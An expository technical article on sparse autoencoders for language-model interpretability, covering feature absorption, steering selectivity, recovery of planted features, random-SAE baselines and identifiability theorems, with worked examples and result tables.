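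The sparsity penalty encourages absorption. Suppose "starts with S" has the direction $(1, 0)$ and the rest of the meaning of "short" has the direction $(0, 1)$, so the activation for "short" is $(1, 1)$. An SAE with one latent for each direction needs two active latents with a total value of 2. If the latent for "short" points along $(0.71, 0.71)$ instead, it can produce the same activation alone with a value of 1.41. Both SAEs reconstruct the activation exactly, but the second has a lower sparsity penalty.

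The letter latent must then output 0 on "short", or the copy would contain the letter twice. Its encoder can do this by subtracting the second number from the first, which gives 0 for "short" and 1 for an S-word whose activation has no component in the second direction. Someone who reads the letter latent's top examples would see only words that start with S and could easily miss that "short" is an exception.

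Absorption loses no information here because "short" always starts with S. The same applies whenever one concept entails another. If a model represents both "in France" and "in Europe", an SAE could activate one fewer latent by including Europe in its France latent. The Europe latent would then activate for Rome but not for Paris, even though the model represents both cities as European.

Later work turned the first-letter procedure into one of SAEBench's metrics. Chanin left it out of his audit because it diagnoses one specific failure instead of measuring general quality. Matryoshka SAEs address the cause more directly, because their loss adds up the losses of the nested dictionaries, whose sizes are $m_1 < m_2 < \dots$:

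$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \left( \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_m\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S_m \right) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m$ is the reconstruction that uses only the first $m$ latents. A small inner dictionary has too few latents to give every S-word its own, so training favors a latent for the letter in general.

### Four concepts from a grammar

The first-letter experiments examine one type of concept at a time. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) used sentences in which four concepts vary together: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They generated 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences with a probabilistic grammar, which builds sentences by choosing rules at random. To make two values correlate, such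 as positive sentiment and science, they repeated the sentences that contained both.

They ran the sentences through Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B without changing either model, so the correlations affected only the SAEs and probes trained on the activations. The experiment can therefore show how these methods perform on correlated data, but not how a language model would represent two concepts that always appeared together in its training data.

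The SAEs included ReLU SAEs; Top-K SAEs, which keep a fixed number of latents active; SSAEs, which learn from the difference between the activations of two texts; and SpADE, which makes weaker assumptions about the geometry of concepts.

Mueller and colleagues measured how well single latents matched the concepts by finding the latent that correlated best with each concept value and averaging these correlations. Linear probes did substantially better than the SAEs until the correlation between the concepts reached about 0.9. SSAEs and Top-K SAEs did best among the SAEs. Public SAEs trained on large collections of natural text did about as well as the best SAEs trained on the grammar.

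The best single match can be poor for two different reasons, because a latent may respond to several concepts or a concept may be spread over several latents. Two further scores separate these cases. Let $R_{ij}$ be the importance of latent $i$ for predicting concept $j$, as a share of a total of 1. The disentanglement of latent $i$ and the completeness of concept $j$ are

$$D_i = 1 + \sum_j R_{ij} \log R_{ij}, \qquad C_j = 1 + \sum_i R_{ij} \log R_{ij}$$

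The shares run over the concepts for $D$ and over the latents for $C$. Suppose there are four concepts and the logarithm has base 4. A latent that helps predict only tense has $D = 1$, one equally important for all four concepts has $D = 0$, and one equally important for only two has $D = 0.5$.

All the SAE designs had high disentanglement, meaning that most latents responded to only one of the four concepts, but fairly low completeness, meaning that each concept was spread over several latents. Simple classifiers could recover the concepts almost perfectly from the latents, but they generally needed about ten latents to reach their best accuracy. These dictionaries therefore represent "past tense", a single unit on the expert's list, with a group of latents.

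### Steering one concept and measuring the others

These results suggest that changing a latent for tense should affect tense and little else. To test this, Mueller and colleagues took the latent that correlated best with each concept value and set it to five times its highest value in the training data. They added the SAE's reconstruction error back so that only the steering could change the result. They then used a probe on the model's final layer to measure how the log-odds of every concept value changed.

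Write $\Delta_{ij}$ for the change in concept value $j$ after steering the latent for $i$. Selectivity asks whether a latent changes only its own concept, and independence asks whether a concept changes only through its own latent:

$$\text{Selectivity}_i = \frac{|\Delta_{ii}|}{\sum_j |\Delta_{ij}|}, \qquad \text{Independence}_i = \frac{|\Delta_{ii}|}{\sum_j |\Delta_{ji}|}$$

The sums include the values of the other three concepts, but not the alternatives within the same concept, such as "present" when the target is "past". If steering the latent for "past" raises the log-odds of the past tense by 2 and the changes in the other concepts add up to 4, its selectivity is 0.5. The scores have no upper limit.

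These are the mean scores:

| SAE | Correlation in its training data | Pythia: independence | Pythia: selectivity | Gemma: independence | Gemma: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
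| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

Steering usually increased the target concept, but it also changed unrelated concepts. The highest individual scores were much better than the means, up to 1.67 for independence and 1.29 for selectivity, so steering could change some concepts fairly selectively. Higher correlation in the training data did not consistently worsen the scores.

The scores look worse than they are because each denominator adds up many side effects. For tense, it sums the effects on nine values of other concepts, so a selectivity of 0.29 means the average side effect is less than 40% as large as the intended effect. That is still a large side effect for latents that had each seemed to respond to one concept.

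Disjointness asks whether two interventions interact. Two latents are disjoint if steering both at once has the same effect as adding up their separate effects:

$$\Delta_{(i \text{ and } j),\, i} = \Delta_{ii} + \Delta_{ji}$$

For example, if the latent for "past" raises the past tense by 2 and the latent for "science" raises it by 0.6, steering both should raise it by 2.6. Mueller and colleagues tried five steering strengths and compared the predicted changes with the actual ones. The predictions explained 98% to 100% of the variation, even for SAEs trained on strongly correlated concepts.

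The latents were therefore almost perfectly disjoint but not selective. In the example, the latent for "science" affects tense, although in a completely predictable way. Mueller and colleagues conclude that two concepts can have features that don't interact without being independent. Additivity may also not be very informative about the concepts, because a model that responded roughly linearly to any added vector would give the same result.

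The side effects may occur because the best-correlated latent detects a concept in the input without controlling the output, a distinction Arad and colleagues drew in their work on steering. They could also occur because five times the highest observed value is far outside the model's normal range. RAVEL swaps in values from real prompts to avoid this problem. Mueller and colleagues add that their grammar produces a narrow range of text and that they examined only four concepts, all of them categories.

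Even with these limits, the experiment distinguishes two easily confused senses of "atomic". A latent can respond to only one of the labelled concepts even if it can't be used to change that concept alone.

### Recovering planted features

Researchers who create artificial activations know the correct directions and can compare an SAE's directions with them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the features, and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them with random strengths. They gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and number of active latents. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent had nearly the same direction.

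When all features were equally common, three of the four designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent. The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on how many latents can be active for each activation, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so one activation can use more latents than another.

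They then made some features much rarer than others, as in real data. The most common features could occur in about 6% of activations and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%. They learned almost only the most common ones. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct activations well and still be largely wrong, even when a correct dictionary of the same size exists.

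This test is simpler than real data in that its features occur independently, but it is unusually crowded, with 20 features active in 100 dimensions. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) introduces a larger test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and about 34 features active at once. Two thirds of the features belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature can occur only with its more general parent, as "golden retriever" occurs only with "dog". Some features are also correlated.

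Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features in the data, because they assume that SAEs for real language models are also too small. They scored each latent by how accurately it detected the feature it matched best. The best design, Matryoshka, had an F1 score of about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for supervised probes trained on the 4,096 most common features. Every feature in this data is a direction by construction, so they argue that SAEs' failures can't all be due to the linear representation hypothesis being wrong.

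However, mixing correlated features can help a dictionary that is too small, since one latent can then partly represent two of them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat this as the problem to solve, not a flaw in their test. They also found that SAEs using matching pursuit, which picks latents one at a time, reconstructed the activations best but recovered the features poorly. As the researchers crowded the features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained more of the variance, but their latents became less accurate.

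The best design differed between the two sets of experiments. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their own SAEs on SynthSAEBench, TopK's directions were the most similar to the true ones and Matryoshka's the least. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found Matryoshka best. The studies used different training settings and somewhat different measures of recovery, so the ranking probably depends on more than the design.

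Planted features can also show whether a benchmark gives high scores to the right dictionary. Chanin's audit included an artificial SAE that was perfect by construction. One SAEBench test uses an SAE to remove a spurious concept from a classifier, such as gender from a classifier of professions. This test ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Sparse probing did better. When the probe used four latents to detect single features, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.76 with how well each SAE had recovered the planted directions.

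The audit also covered the case where a human concept isn't a single feature. For instance, a model might represent "is the letter L" as "capital L or lowercase l". Chanin imitated this by using probes to detect combinations of two or three planted features. Sparse probing still tracked recovery of the planted features fairly well, so a dictionary can score well on a concept that has no latent of its own.

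### Comparing trained SAEs with random ones

For real activations, where nobody knows the correct directions, Korznikov and colleagues tested whether standard scores could distinguish a fully trained SAE from one with random parts. They trained three restricted versions on Gemma-2-2B. The first kept its random decoder fixed, so it could learn when to use each direction but not the directions themselves. The second kept its random encoder fixed, so it could learn only the activation thresholds and the directions. The third, called soft-frozen, could change its decoder, but each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

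These are the average results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12, with about 160 active latents:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

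The soft-frozen SAE also scored 0.88 for how well a language model could describe its latents, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one. Some of the descriptions were abstract, such as words that express kindness. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the standard scores aren't sufficient evidence that an SAE has found meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the evaluations, not of SAEs in general.

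No restricted version matched the trained SAE on every measure, so the results do not show that random SAEs are as good as trained ones. The random decoder came close in probing with one latent, but its Disentangle score of 0.55 was not far above the 0.5 or so that an intervention can get by changing nothing. Across all the models and designs tested, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent and 20 of 30 for RAVEL.

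Nor are the soft-frozen directions very random. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start $\mathbf{r}$ can have the form

$$\mathbf{v} = 0.8\,\mathbf{r} + 0.6\,\mathbf{u}$$

where $\mathbf{u}$ is any unit vector perpendicular to $\mathbf{r}$. Training can choose $\mathbf{u}$, so the latent can reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen latent has practically no chance of matching an arbitrary feature exactly, but it can still learn a large part of one. The encoder is also free to learn when the latent should activate.

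They tightened the limit to 0.95, which still allows a similarity of about 0.31. The Disentangle score fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64. These small drops and the random encoder's Disentangle score of 0.64 support their argument better than the original comparison does.

The RAVEL results for other models are less useful for evaluating the random versions, because even the fully trained SAEs had hardly any success. They scored only between 0.51 and 0.53 at layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B.

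The nearest thing to a published reply is Chanin's audit, which cites the study and calls its own approach complementary. Its results partly agree with the study's, since most of the scores could not reliably distinguish similar SAEs. But its results with planted features suggest that sparse probing does measure something about a dictionary's quality, even if a random SAE can also score respectably. Karvonen and colleagues had randomised the language model instead of the SAE. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* applies that control to a wide range of Pythia models, and in many settings the random and trained models gave similar description and reconstruction scores.

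### A basis that leaves no trace

In all these tests, the experimenter knows which features went into the data, but the SAE receives only the resulting activations. A toy model with two hidden dimensions shows why this can make the comparison unfair. Suppose every text has a tense and a voice, which the model stores in opposite pairs: past at $(1, 0)$, present at $(-1, 0)$, active at $(0, 1)$ and passive at $(0, -1)$. If the two concepts in a text always have the same strength, a past active text lies at a positive multiple of $(1, 1)$, and all the activations lie on the two diagonals.

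Researchers who trained SAEs on data of this form found that the latents mostly pointed along the diagonals. An SAE learned "past active" and "present passive" where the researchers expected "past" and "passive". They first regarded this as a failure because the SAE had combined features that should have been separate.

Critics objected that the SAE had no way to identify the original four features, because four features that pointed along the diagonals and occurred one at a time would have produced exactly the same activations. The diagonal description is also sparser, by the same arithmetic as for the word "short". The experimenters accepted the objection for this dataset. An algorithm can't reasonably be faulted for finding the simpler of two sets of features that generate identical data.

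The case is less clear if the strengths of tense and voice vary independently. The activations then fill a square evenly, and the SAEs learned the diagonals even more consistently. Unlike the two diagonal lines, the square does contain information about the original features. Its sides are parallel to the tense and voice directions, and the two coordinates are statistically independent only along those directions, so an algorithm that looked for independent concepts could find tense and voice.

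An SAE is trained to find sparse descriptions instead, and here the sparsity penalty is slightly lower for the diagonals. If the strengths are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the activations in an exact description add up to 1 on average with the original directions and 0.94 with the diagonal ones. The SAE is wrong only in the sense that its objective differs from what the experimenters wanted.

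The strongest case against the SAE comes from data in which concepts sometimes occur alone. If 75% of the texts have only a tense or only a voice, the original directions need an average total of 0.63 and the diagonals 0.77, so the original directions are clearly better here by the SAE's own standard. SAEs trained on such data found them more often, but not reliably, so training sometimes failed to find the better solution.

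Even in the dataset with no trace, the original features aren't arbitrary for the toy model. Its output layer has a separate output for each of the four features, so its weights distinguish past from present regardless of voice. An SAE trained only on the hidden activations doesn't have access to this information, but a researcher can recover it by intervening on the activations and observing the outputs.

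## When theory says there is one correct set of features

The toy models raise the more general question of whether activations contain enough information to determine the features behind them. Features are identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions allow only one set of them, apart from trivial changes such as reordering. Without assumptions, features are never identifiable, but under certain conditions a sparse set is the only one that fits.

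### Why data alone is not enough

Suppose that texts vary in formality, $z_1$, and enthusiasm, $z_2$. The two are independent, and each follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. We can define two new factors by rotating the axes by 45 degrees:

$$u = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Both $u$ and $v$ have variance $(1+1)/2 = 1$, and their covariance is $(1-1)/2 = 0$. Since they are jointly Gaussian, they are also independent. The cloud of texts is round, so it looks the same from every angle. The cloud alone therefore gives no basis for an algorithm to report formality and enthusiasm instead of $u$ and $v$, although changing a text's formality alone would change both $u$ and $v$.

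Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the problem extends beyond Gaussians. If independent factors have a probability density, they can be mixed in infinitely many ways that make every new factor depend on every old one but leave the overall distribution unchanged. One way to mix two uniform factors, which fill a square, is to convert each to a Gaussian, rotate the pair, and convert each back.

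That conversion bends the axes, so a method that allows only linear maps can't use it. This is why such a method could, in principle, recover tense and voice when the toy model's activations filled a square. More generally, a method can recover independent non-Gaussian signals from a linear mixture, but usually not from a nonlinear one.

Locatello and colleagues conclude that unsupervised learning needs assumptions about both the method and the data. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, and the random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. They could not pick out the good models without labels. In a follow-up, *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), they note that the theorem does not account for structure in real data that might favour one solution.

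### How sparsity helps, and when it favours compounds

SAEs rely on the assumption that most features are absent from most texts. Suppose two features with perpendicular directions each occur in 10% of texts, independently. If each axis follows one feature's direction, a text has 0.2 non-zero coordinates on average. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, almost every text with either feature has two non-zero coordinates, and the average rises to $2 \times 0.19 = 0.38$. Most texts with either feature have only one, so they lie along one of two lines, and axes that follow those lines give the fewest non-zero coordinates.

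But sparsity can also favour compounds. Suppose each text describes one object, which has one of three colours and one of three shapes. Every colour and shape has a strength of 1, and the six directions are perpendicular. The activation for a blue square is then $\mathbf{d}_{\text{blue}} + \mathbf{d}_{\text{square}}$, which has length $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Leaving aside the SAE's constant offsets, two dictionaries describe this data exactly:

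| | One latent per colour and per shape | One latent per combination |
|---|---|---|
| Latents in the dictionary | 6 | 9 |
| Active latents per text ($L_0$) | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of latent values ($L_1$) | 2 | 1.41 |

Both penalties favour a latent for "blue square". This is true even if the directions aren't perpendicular, because the sum of two vectors is never longer than their two lengths added together. Till (2024) argued in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* that the $L_1$ penalty could make SAEs learn common combinations in this way. The experiments in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* were a response to that argument.

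The dictionary with separate latents is smaller, and its advantage grows quickly. With ten colours, ten shapes and ten sizes, it needs 30 latents, while a dictionary of combinations needs 1,000.

Counting bits doesn't clearly favour either dictionary. Because all strengths are 1, we only need to say which latents are active. Naming two of six latents takes $2\log_2 6 \approx 5.2$ bits, and naming one of nine takes 3.2. But one of the two is always a colour and the other a shape, and a code that uses this fact needs only $2\log_2 3 \approx 3.2$ bits, the same as for the combinations.

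### A theorem of uniqueness

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give conditions under which dictionaries of compounds can't compete. They start from a stricter version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every activation is exactly a weighted sum of $M$ directions, called atoms. The strengths are never negative, and at most $K$ of them are non-zero for any text. The directions have length one and form the columns of a matrix $\mathbf{A}$. For some constant $\gamma > 0$, they must satisfy

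$$\|\mathbf{A}\mathbf{v}\| \ge \gamma\,\|\mathbf{v}\| \quad \text{for every } \mathbf{v} \text{ with at most } 2K \text{ non-zero entries}$$

Two descriptions with $K$ active atoms each can differ in at most $2K$ entries, so this condition ensures that different descriptions give different activations. The earlier example with France, physics and cooking in two dimensions does not meet the condition for $K = 2$, because the three directions add up to zero.

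Now consider a competing dictionary with $m$ entries, at most $k$ of them active at once, that also reproduces every activation exactly and meets the same kind of condition. Peng and colleagues' Theorem 1 applies if the atoms are "rich", a requirement explained below. It has three consequences:

- No competing dictionary has $k < K$, however many entries it has.
- A competing dictionary with $m = M$ and $k = K$ contains the same atoms, possibly in a different order.
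- A competing dictionary with $m < M$ needs at least $2K$ active entries for some texts.

Richness requires that, for every set of $K$ atoms, the strengths on texts whose active atoms all belong to that set do not fit into a finite number of subspaces of dimension less than $K$. For $K = 2$, these subspaces are lines through the origin, so the strengths of every pair of atoms must occur in infinitely many ratios.

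The proof is easiest to follow with colours and shapes. Suppose blue and square occur in infinitely many ratios. A single latent for "blue square" covers only one ratio, which is one line in the plane spanned by the two directions. Finitely many lines can't cover all the ratios, so a dictionary with two active entries must contain a pair that spans the whole blue–square plane. By the same argument, it must contain a pair that spans the blue–circle plane. These planes meet only along the blue direction, and the condition on the directions implies that the two pairs share exactly one entry, which must therefore point along blue. The general proof uses $K$-dimensional spaces in place of planes.

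To rule out a smaller competing dictionary, the proof links each atom to the entries in that dictionary needed to build it. Any group of up to $2K$ atoms is linearly independent, so building it takes at least as many entries as it has atoms. If $k < 2K$, any $K$ atoms together also use at most $2K - 1$ entries. Peng and colleagues show from these two facts that each atom can be assigned a different entry, so the competing dictionary can't be smaller.

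In practice, leaving out atoms could be much more costly than doubling $K$. They also prove that, for almost every choice of atomic directions in $d$ dimensions, an exact dictionary with $m > d$ entries satisfies

$$k \ge 1 + (d - 1)\,\frac{M - m}{M}$$

If there are 3,072 dimensions and 100,000 rich atoms, a dictionary with 90,000 entries would need at least 309 active entries for some texts. Peng and colleagues used AI to complete their proofs and checked the results in Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

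### Which concepts are rich enough

The original colours and shapes fail the richness condition in two ways. Blue and square occur only in the ratio 1:1, and red and blue never occur together. Theorem 1 therefore doesn't apply, and the nine-latent dictionary is the kind of competitor it would otherwise rule out, with $k = 1$ and $K = 2$.

The fixed strengths are the more serious failure. If any two colours or shapes could occur together but their strengths stayed at 1, each pair would lie on a single line and could have its own latent. If the strengths of colour and shape instead varied independently over a continuous range, the argument about planes would still work, even though no object is both red and blue. Blue, for example, would occur with both squares and circles, so any dictionary with two active entries would have to contain all six original directions. Richness is therefore not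 necessary for uniqueness, though it is sufficient.

Strictly speaking, no finite collection of texts is rich, because each activation lies on its own line. But exploiting this would require a dictionary with a separate entry for almost every text. For dictionaries of a practical size, very many ratios may be nearly as good as infinitely many.

Among concepts in language, the topics of whole texts probably come closest to being rich. A text can be mostly about tennis and slightly about England, or the reverse, and a writer can combine almost any topics. The theorem covers every possible input, so unusual combinations count even if they never appear in the training data. But it requires every set of $K$ atoms to occur together, which is hard to satisfy if $K$ is in the dozens.

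The condition is harder to meet for single words. A word starts with only one letter, a verb form usually has one tense, and a city is usually in one country. The model may also represent such facts with nearly fixed strengths. The condition fails when one concept entails another, because if "in France" never occurs without "in Europe", a set of atoms that includes France but not Europe has no texts in which France is active. First letters, tenses and the attributes in RAVEL are popular for testing SAEs because they are easy to label, but they are among the concepts for which Theorem 1 guarantees the least. Peng and colleagues run their experiments on embeddings of whole texts.

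### What a dictionary that is too small can find

Theorem 1 concerns exact descriptions, but real SAEs only approximate the activations and probably have fewer latents than the model has features. Theorem 2, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, covers this case. It requires a sufficiently varied training distribution:

1. When an atom is active, each other atom is inactive with at least some minimum probability.
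2. Given which atoms are active, their strengths are spread over the whole range from 0 to 1, without gaps or spikes.

Not every combination has to occur, so mutually exclusive colours meet these requirements if their strengths vary. Fixed strengths still fail.

Let $p_i$ be the proportion of texts on which atom $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these proportions for all atoms except the $m$ most common. Consider a dictionary with $m$ entries, at most $K$ of them active at once, whose squared error is within a constant factor of the best possible. It recovers every atom for which

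$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

where $C$ does not depend on $m$ or $M$. "Recovers" means that some latent has nearly the same direction as the atom and is active on nearly the same texts. As the dictionary grows, $T(m)$ shrinks, so the theorem guarantees more of the most common atoms.

The proof first compares the learned dictionary with one that contains the $m$ most common atoms. The error of this second dictionary is at most proportional to $T(m)$, so the learned dictionary must also be accurate on common sets of atoms. The proof then shows that, for each common set, some set of $K$ latents spans nearly the same space. Different activations in that space could use different latents, but the condition on the directions ensures that similar activations have similar descriptions. There is therefore a region in which the same latents are always active. Comparing sets that share only one atom then isolates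 that atom, as with blue.

The guarantee is weak in practice. If the proportions fall off as $1/i^2$, a dictionary 100 times larger is guaranteed to recover only about 10 times as many atoms. The constant $C$ is also very large, exceeding $10^{19}$ even for $K = 2$ by the formulas in the proof. An atom that occurs in a tenth of all texts would then be guaranteed to be recovered only if the omitted atoms' proportions summed to less than $10^{-20}$. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is weak, and in their simulations SAEs recovered far more atoms than the theorem guarantees. The theorem supports the prediction that larger dictionaries keep the common features of smaller ones, but only experiments can show whether this happens at realistic sizes.

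When two atoms always occur together in the training data, the activations don't determine their directions. If every text about Wimbledon also mentioned strawberries and vice versa, the activations would fill part of the plane between the Wimbledon and strawberry directions. Any two directions that enclosed this part could describe the activations equally well. Researchers could resolve this by adding texts that mention only one of the two. If no such text is possible, they would need other evidence, such as how later layers respond when the activation changes along each direction.

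### Parents and children

Concepts such as "dog" and "labrador" violate the first requirement of Theorem 2, because the parent concept is always active when the child concept is. Theorem 3 extends the result to families of one parent and two children, assuming that exactly one child is active whenever the parent is, that each child occurs often enough, and that the strengths vary freely. If a family is common enough, the dictionary contains a separate latent for each of its three concepts, active on nearly the same texts as that concept.

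The proof compares the latents shared by different groups of texts. Texts about labradors share a "dog" latent and a "labrador" latent, while texts about dogs of any breed share only the "dog" latent. The difference between the two sets of shared latents identifies the "labrador" latent.

However, Theorem 3 does not determine the directions. Let $\mathbf{a}_p$ and $\mathbf{a}_c$ be the directions of parent and child, with strengths $z_p$ and $z_c$. For any $\lambda \ge 0$,

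$$z_p\,\mathbf{a}_p + z_c\,\mathbf{a}_c = (z_p + \lambda z_c)\,\mathbf{a}_p + z_c\,(\mathbf{a}_c - \lambda\,\mathbf{a}_p)$$

Suppose "dog" has direction $(1, 0)$ and strength 2, and "labrador" has direction $(0, 1)$ and strength 1, so the activation is $(2, 1)$. With $\lambda = 1$, the strength of "dog" becomes 3 and the direction for "labrador" becomes $(-1, 1)$, before rescaling to length one. The activation is still $(2, 1)$, and both latents are active on the same texts as before.

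The two versions detect labradors equally well but differ when used to intervene on the model. Switching off the "labrador" latent leaves the activation at $(2, 0)$ in the original version and at $(3, 0)$ in the rewritten one. So even if theory guarantees a separate latent for a concept, it may not determine what counts as removing that concept.

### A theory in which parents and children can't coexist

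Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion, that an optimal dictionary never contains a latent that is active only when another one is. Dorrell starts from the usual SAE objective, with squared error, an $L_1$ penalty and non-negative strengths, and derives conditions that any solution must meet if small changes can't improve it. The analysis does not assume that atoms exist or that the data has any particular structure.

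The example with dogs shows why the conclusions differ. With the original directions, the activation $(2, 1)$ has an $L_1$ penalty of $2 + 1 = 3$. If we tilt the "labrador" direction towards "dog", to $(0.6, 0.8)$, a strength of 1.25 for each latent gives the same activation, and the penalty falls to 2.5. The tilt works because "dog" is active in every text about labradors, so its strength can fall to compensate. If "labrador" could occur alone, "dog" would need a negative strength, which the SAE doesn't allow.

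Peng and colleagues limit the number of active latents and use no $L_1$ penalty. Both versions have two active latents, so tilting the direction does not improve the objective.

For two latents $i$ and $j$ at an angle $\theta$, Dorrell's condition simplifies to

$$-\cos\theta \;\in\; \left[\;\min_{z_i = 0} \frac{z_j - \mu_j}{\mu_j},\;\; \max_{z_i = 0} \frac{z_j - \mu_j}{\mu_j}\;\right]$$

where $\mu_j$ is the mean of $z_j$, and the minimum and maximum are over texts on which latent $i$ is inactive. If $j$ is independent of $i$ and has a strength of 1 on 10% of texts, the range is from −1 to 9, so any angle is allowed. If $i$ is "dog" and $j$ is "labrador", $z_j$ is always 0 when $z_i$ is, and the range shrinks to the single value −1. The angle must then be zero, which would make the two latents identical.

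An SAE can avoid this problem by making its latents mutually exclusive, for example with separate latents for "labrador", "poodle" and "other dogs". This explains feature splitting and feature absorption. An SAE trained with an $L_1$ penalty may therefore lack a general latent for "dog" even if the language model has a general feature for it.

Real SAEs are consistent with this explanation. In an SAE for GPT-2 Small, none of about 14 million pairs of latents violated the condition on the kind of text used to train the SAE. Peng and colleagues found 114,762 parent–child pairs in an SAE that limits the number of active latents, but the comparison isn't controlled, since that SAE was also much larger and described a different model's embeddings. Violations did appear when Dorrell ran the GPT-2 SAE on French Wikipedia, where a latent for French loan words was active whenever a latent for words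 like "as" was. So whether two latents form a hierarchy depends partly on the text.

The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and they describe an ideal solution that a real encoder may not reach. Even so, they suggest that the number of latents for a concept can depend on how common it is. Dorrell proves that when activations vary along only one line and the penalty is small, an optimal dictionary has one latent if the variable is at its minimum on more than half of the texts. Otherwise it has two, which point in opposite directions. So a scale from informal to formal could become separate latents for "formal" and "informal".

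With an unlimited number of latents, the argument for "blue square" applies to every text. If a text activates two latents with different directions, a new latent that points at the text's activation can describe it just as accurately with a lower $L_1$ penalty. An optimal dictionary therefore needs only one latent for each ray of data that extends from the constant offset. When Dorrell trained a dictionary with 30 latents on points arranged in a cross, only four became active, one for each arm. But if concepts occur in many different ratios, almost every text lies on its own ray and so needs its own latent. Variation in strength thus helps to identify the atoms when the number of active latents is limited, but under an $L_1$ penalty it makes latents split without limit.

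### Atoms defined by angles

Instead of deriving uniqueness from richness, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models*, include geometry in the definition of an atom. Every activation must be a sum of a few atoms, and the atoms must be nearly orthogonal to one another. They don't use ordinary angles, which depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Instead, they put the atoms in the columns of a matrix $\mathbf{D}$ and define the inner product

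$$\langle \mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}_j \rangle = \mathbf{d}_i^\top (\mathbf{D}\mathbf{D}^\top)^{-1}\, \mathbf{d}_j$$

However, this measure depends on the atoms it is supposed to test. If there are as many atoms as dimensions, any set of linearly independent directions is perfectly orthogonal by this measure, including $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. Orthogonality then can't help choose between sets, so the choice depends on sparsity.

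When there are more atoms than dimensions, the atoms cannot all be orthogonal, and the two criteria can conflict. In the example with colours and shapes, the six separate directions are orthogonal. The nine combinations need only one active latent per text, but they are not all orthogonal, since "blue square" and "blue circle" have a cosine similarity of 0.4 by this measure. Hu and colleagues' definition takes the sparsity level as given, so it does not determine which dictionary is right.

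They prove that SAEs with a threshold activation function can identify the atoms, and test the theory with two scores. One is the proportion of variance the units explain. The other, stability, is based on whether different combinations of units remain distinguishable.

| Units | Variance explained | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 100% | 0.5% |
| Ordinary SAE features | 48.8% | 68.2% |
| Units from SAEs matched to the amount of data | 99.9% | 99.8% |

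The last row covers two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1 8B. The scores are high, but the SAE had to exceed a critical size that depended on the amount of data. This may be because more data contains more rare atoms, as Peng and colleagues' theory would predict. A dictionary moving towards one latent per ray would also need to grow with the data, so high scores alone don't show that the units are parts rather than compounds.

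### What each SAE design assumes

Even if the features are identifiable in theory, a particular SAE may be unable to detect them. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) show that each encoder design limits the regions of activation space where a latent can be active. A latent can match a concept only if the concept occupies a region with a shape the encoder allows.

In ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, each latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can detect a concept alone only if a flat boundary separates that concept from the others. If three concepts lie on a line at −2, 0 and 2, any latent that is active at 0 is also active at −2 or 2, so no latent can detect the middle concept alone.

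Top-K SAEs assume that concepts differ in their angles, because latents compete to be among the $K$ most active. This allows more flexible boundaries, but every text gets $K$ active latents. A concept that varies in several dimensions may need more than $K$, while a simple one needs fewer.

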